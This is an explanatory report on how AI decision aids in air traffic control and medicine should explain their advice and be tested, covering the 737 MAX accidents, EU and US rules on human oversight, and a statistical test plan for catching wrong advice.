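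Looking longer at an explanation didn't guarantee learning. The two students who spent the most time on the later pages both used the original version, and both learned very little. Students working through puzzles for an hour or more also have time to read a page they didn't ask for, but a controller with two aircraft converging doesn't have time to confirm that they want to close the explanation.

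Need for cognition doesn't always matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people with high and low need for cognition did not clearly differ in accuracy or mental effort.

Expertise is probably a more practical basis for fitting explanations, because an employer already knows who is a trainee. Bahel and colleagues describe an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations of an AI's suggestions in a decision game helped only the less skilled players. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, explanations written by a language model raised ratings of understanding and trust more among people who had seen fewer such explanations before. Similarly, students in ARTIMATION were more open to the fuller displays than experienced controllers were.

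People with more expertise sometimes want more detail. Bahel and colleagues also describe a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, where clinicians preferred more detailed explanations and patients preferred less detailed ones. The clinicians' training may have let them use the extra detail.

### Comparing the advice with the operator's own solution

After MAHALO, Westin and colleagues suggested explaining why the aid's solution is better than the one the operator prefers. This kind of explanation is called contrastive because it answers the question "why this and not that?"

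To explain how its advice differs from the operator's own solution, the aid needs that solution for comparison. It could predict the solution from past decisions, but MAHALO's personal models did so unreliably. If the prediction is wrong, the operator has to read an argument against a solution they never considered, which doesn't help them. The aid could instead prompt the operator to enter a solution first. This removes the need to predict and gives the operator a chance to think independently, but it takes time and saves the operator less work.

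The aid then has to compare both solutions on the same measures. Suppose it advises a turn that keeps two aircraft 7.7 nautical miles apart, while the controller would have kept them 5.5 miles apart. The display could show that the advised turn gives 2.2 miles more separation but makes the flight one mile longer. The controller could check both figures and decide whether the extra margin is worth the detour. If they care more about a shorter route, the comparison may confirm that their own solution is better.

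The nearest evidence concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to give another answer. For example, an air traffic controller might be told that the aid would not have advised a turn if one aircraft had been flying 20 knots slower. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other kinds, but relied on the AI more and reported less mental effort, particularly when the AI was right. Explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI did not improve accuracy compared with other forms of AI help.

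This is only indirect support for Westin and colleagues' suggestion. A counterfactual explanation shows how the AI's answer would change if the situation were different, while the controller wants to compare two solutions to the same situation. Palod and colleagues came closer by testing arguments for and against an answer, which gave people reasons to doubt the AI as well as to agree with it. But everyone got the same arguments, which did not address what each person would have answered.

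In a fair test, controllers would give their own solution, then see the aid's solution with or without the comparison. The aid's solution should be better in some cases and the controller's in others. If the comparison led controllers to adopt the aid's solution equally often in both kinds of case, it would be persuading them without helping them choose the better solution.

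## How should a safety-critical decision aid explain itself, and how should it be tested?

If a decision aid is right 90% of the time, operators have no good reason to accept more than 90% of its advice. If they accept 95 of 100 recommendations, at least five of those are wrong, so at least half of the aid's ten errors get through. Accepting 90 doesn't prove good judgment either, because those 90 could include all ten errors. A designer who aims only for higher acceptance can succeed by making errors harder to notice.

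Acceptance is a tempting target because an organization can count it every day. Hit rates and correct rejection rates are harder to calculate because they require knowing which advice was wrong, and in daily work people may learn that only after an incident.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX crews could not see

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people (Larcker and Tayan, 2024, *Boeing 737 MAX*). Skraaning and colleagues trace the accidents partly to a decision to hide one automatic function, MCAS, from the pilots.

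Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing than on earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor showed too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor was faulty, so MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots could counter it by trimming the stabilizer by hand, but no display showed them that MCAS was active, and neither their manual nor their training for the new model mentioned it.

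In the SAT model's terms, the crews lacked even level 1 information, which covers what the system is doing. Without it, they had little chance of working out why the aircraft was diving or how to stop it. Boeing had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure indicator for another system. According to its meeting minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

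Engineers in some fields call a system transparent when users don't notice it, as with a good network connection. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with "seeing-into" transparency, which shows operators how the automation works. Boeing chose seeing-through transparency for MCAS. A later journal article, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (2022), calls the result a catastrophic failure of transparency.

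The accidents are less informative about how to explain advice, because MCAS gave no advice. A display also might not have saved the aircraft. The faulty sensor had set off other misleading warnings before MCAS activated, and one more indicator would have competed with them for the pilots' attention.

Skraaning and colleagues leave open which problems call for which kind of transparency, and ask designers to test the choice in realistic conditions with human operators. Some automation works well without explaining itself. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects skids without telling the driver how, and it saves thousands of lives a year. One sensible criterion for whether operators need transparency is whether they have to step in when the automation fails, as Boeing was counting on pilots to do with MCAS. By this criterion, a decision aid always needs transparency, since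 the operator has to judge every piece of advice.

### Which design guidelines rest on measurements?

The air traffic control projects turned their findings into guidelines for designers. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, list twenty guidelines from MAHALO, and the joint guidelines by Cocchioni and colleagues combine lessons from MAHALO and ARTIMATION. Both papers attribute their guidelines to experiments, controllers' feedback and workshops, but neither gives the source of each guideline. The table sorts the main guidelines by comparing them with the projects' published results.

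| Guideline | Main basis | How far the results support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit advice to the controller's usual separation distance | Measured | Controllers whose usual distance was close to the advice responded better, but the groups were small |
| Fit advice to the individual more generally | Measured, mixed | Replayed solutions raised acceptance in MUFASA, but MAHALO's personal advice did not always do best |
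| Don't assume that transparency raises acceptance | Measured | MAHALO found no significant effect of transparency alone |
| Use transparency to improve understanding | Mostly assumed | Controllers' ratings of their understanding barely changed in either project |
| Collect a lot of data on each controller | Experience of building the models | Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a personal model |
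| Keep fuller explanations for less urgent work, such as planning | Controllers' comments | Neither project tested a planning task |
| When time is short, show only the resulting separation | Mainly controllers' comments | ARTIMATION's experts preferred a display much like this |
| Let controllers adjust or reject advice through their existing tools | Controllers' comments | Neither project compared this with a less flexible design |
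| Give advice before the controller has decided what to do | Unclear | Neither project tested timing separately |
| Fit explanations to the individual | Proposal | Neither project tested it |
| Explain why the advice is better than the controller's own solution | Proposal | Neither project tested it |

Cocchioni and colleagues list among MAHALO's conclusions that controllers can do without transparency if the system behaves correctly. That conclusion is risky for an aid that makes mistakes, because the operator's job is to find out whether the system is behaving correctly. MAHALO's advice was always safe, so the project never tested what happens when advice is unsafe. The guideline that a personalized aid needs less transparency has the same problem, since such an aid can also copy its controller's errors.

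The guideline on timing also has a drawback, because early advice leaves controllers without a solution of their own to compare it with. Designers should test whether the time saved outweighs this drawback.

Letting controllers reject advice is justified even without much data. Controllers liked being able to change the advice, and Cocchioni and colleagues believe this benefit outweighs the slight loss when someone replaces an optimal solution with a worse one. If an aid is sometimes wrong, being able to reject its advice is also the operator's main protection against its errors.

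### What clinicians asked for

Clinicians face the same choice between a short explanation and a full one. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Each saw the same model described in three formats: a Model Card, which is a summary that developers write mainly for other developers; Model Facts, a short sheet for clinicians modelled on drug labels; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for scientific papers. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least.

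Mingels (2026) analyzed the interviews a second time and concluded that clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance they could act on. They wanted to know how to use an output in their existing work, while the AI experts cared more about technical characteristics and performance figures.

The clinicians did want some technical facts, provided these helped them decide whether to apply the output to their patient. They asked who was in the training data and whom the developers had left out. One wanted to know whether a model built on patients at one stage of cancer would suit a patient at the next. Mingels describes what can go wrong without this information. A Dutch tool called INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment, but people had used it to guide the choice of first treatment, for which it gave inadequate recommendations.

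Several clinicians also found the usual performance figures hard to use. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. A cardiologist or oncologist choosing a treatment needs something narrower, such as how many patients the model would miss at the threshold where they would act. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still perform poorly on a specific question.

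Participants disagreed about warnings. Some AI experts wanted the software to refuse to make predictions for patients outside its intended group, or at least to show a pop-up. Some clinicians thought that decision was theirs, because a fit 72-year-old may have more in common with younger patients. Others expected colleagues to ignore yet another pop-up. They preferred a short summary inside the software they already used, with details on request.

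Designers can use these interviews to decide what to put on the screen first, but not to predict what will improve decisions. All eight clinicians worked in specialized or academic hospitals, and many others who were invited declined. The experiments that let operators choose their own display also suggest that people can ask for information that doesn't help them.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. As adopted in 2024, its Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stay aware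 of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply.
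- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission can limit them where those laws protect people equally well.
- Civil aviation has no such date. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

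The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component. The definition covers both components meant to prevent or reduce risks and components whose failure endangers people. The regulation's preamble excludes systems meant only for "user assistance" or "performance optimisation" from the first group. A developer could describe an aid that shortens flight paths in those terms, but the aid would still seem to fall in the second group if its advice could bring two aircraft too close together.

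Articles 13 and 14 concern what developers provide. Requiring "effective" oversight comes close to requiring a result, but neither article requires developers to show that overseers catch wrong output. Organizations that use the systems have similar duties. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also support their staff's knowledge of AI, but since July 2026 the law has stated that they need not guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

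Technical standards could still add a test of how people use the output. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The Act also restricts some of the adaptive displays described earlier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition at work among the banned practices. The law makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, and a display that responds to a firefighter's emotions would need that exception.

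The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for developers of machine-learning systems. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, it separates explanations for engineers, who need to understand the algorithm, from "operational" explanations for front-line staff. The 2024 edition asks developers to design operational explanations that help the recipient judge whether a decision is appropriate, and to time them to suit the urgency of the situation. These are good aims, but a developer can design an explanation for that purpose without measuring whether it helps controllers reject more wrong advice.

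The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, excludes some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The developer doesn't have to show that clinicians carry out this review. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, partly because hurried clinicians are more prone to automation bias.

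Software that does count as a device can face a stricter test. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends that developers watch at least 15 people from each group of users perform the critical tasks under realistic conditions. Of the requirements described here, this comes closest to showing that people use a system well. But it is designed to find serious errors in use, and 15 people may see too little wrong advice to show how often they would accept it.

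### A test plan for one aid

Suppose a developer has built an aid that advises air traffic controllers how to resolve conflicts. The plain display shows only the advised heading. The explained display also marks every aircraft the aid checked and shows how close the turn would come to each one, so that a controller can spot an aircraft the aid missed. The developer wants to know whether this extra information helps.

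The developer recruits 24 licensed controllers, and each first resolves 60 conflicts without the aid. This shows how much room each controller usually leaves between aircraft, how consistent they are, and how often they make mistakes.

Each controller then receives 100 pieces of advice with each display, 80 right and 20 wrong. Independent experts check every piece beforehand and count advice as wrong only if it would bring aircraft closer together than the legal minimum. Some errors are visible in the explanation, which may leave out an aircraft, for example. In others the explanation is wrong too, perhaps because the aid has the wrong altitude for an aircraft and marks it as safely clear. If controllers accept more of this second kind of error with the explained display, the marks make the advice more convincing without helping controllers judge it. Some right advice should also come with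 a flawed explanation, so that controllers can't just reject all advice with an odd-looking explanation.

The simulator runs a full sector with radio calls and both light and heavy traffic. It doesn't pause after each piece of advice, and controllers fill in questionnaires only at the end of a session. At two minutes per conflict, the 200 pieces of advice take nearly seven hours, spread over several days. Half of the controllers start with the plain display and half with the one with explanations.

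**Scoring.** The developer records the hit rate and correct rejection rate separately for each display, and can calculate d′ and c from them. The developer also compares how controllers respond to correct advice that is close to their usual separation and correct advice that is far from it. This would show whether explanations make controllers reject advice because it is unfamiliar. If a controller replaces correct advice with an equally good turn, the developer should count that separately from a rejection that makes things worse.

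Separate rates also let the developer apply the results to an aid that is wrong less often. Suppose the explanation lowers the correct rejection rate by five percentage points, and accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice. In a test where 20 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, the controller accepts one more wrong piece. To offset that harm, the controller must accept ten more of the 80 right pieces, a rise of 12.5 points in the hit rate. If the real aid is wrong only once in 100 pieces, a rise of about half a point is enough. But if accepting wrong advice does a thousand times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the real aid needs a rise of about 50 points. The developer should agree on how to weigh the two errors before seeing the results.

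### How much 20 wrong cases can show

Testing a controller on 20 pieces of wrong advice gives only a rough estimate of how often that controller catches errors. If the controller rejects 14 of the 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%.

| Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice rejected | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
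| 80 | 56 | 70% | 59–79% |
| 320 | 224 | 70% | 65–75% |

Even a controller who rejects all 20 wrong pieces of advice might accept one in seven over a longer period. Comparing two displays is even harder. If the same controller rejects 14 of 20 with the plain display and 18 of 20 with the explained one, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .24). An employer therefore shouldn't use such a test to certify individual controllers or to choose a display for each one.

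The group result is more precise, because 24 controllers make 480 decisions about wrong advice with each display. If the average correct rejection rate is about 70% and the explanation affects everyone equally, the test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a change of eight percentage points. If some controllers benefit and others don't, the average change would have to be larger to be detectable. The developer should also vary which errors each controller sees by drawing them from a larger pool. If everyone sees the same 20, the result may depend on how easy those are to spot.

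The test makes errors far more common than they should be in service, which probably keeps controllers more alert. Testing with a realistic error rate would take too long. If the aid is wrong once in every 100 pieces of advice, a controller would need to review about 2,000 pieces to see 20 errors, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each.

### Testing again after weeks of use

A second test after six weeks would show whether the benefit lasts. Controllers may stop reading the marks once the aid has been right many times in a row, or they may learn where it tends to fail and no longer need them. During those weeks, half of the controllers would use the plain display and half the explained one, in regular simulator sessions where errors are as rare as in service. All of them would then repeat the test with new conflicts.

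This comparison is much less precise than the first because it compares two separate groups of 12 controllers. If controllers' true rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. Adjusting for each controller's score in the first test would make the comparison more precise. Without that adjustment, detecting an eight-point difference would take nearly 80 controllers per group.

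The developer can also plant a single serious error near the end of the six weeks, before the second test. This is the plan's closest match to the most important situation, in which an operator receives a wrong recommendation after many correct ones. Each controller can be tested this way only once, because they will be more suspicious afterwards. If six of the 12 controllers in a group reject the bad advice, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, so several air traffic control centres would have to run the same test and pool their results.
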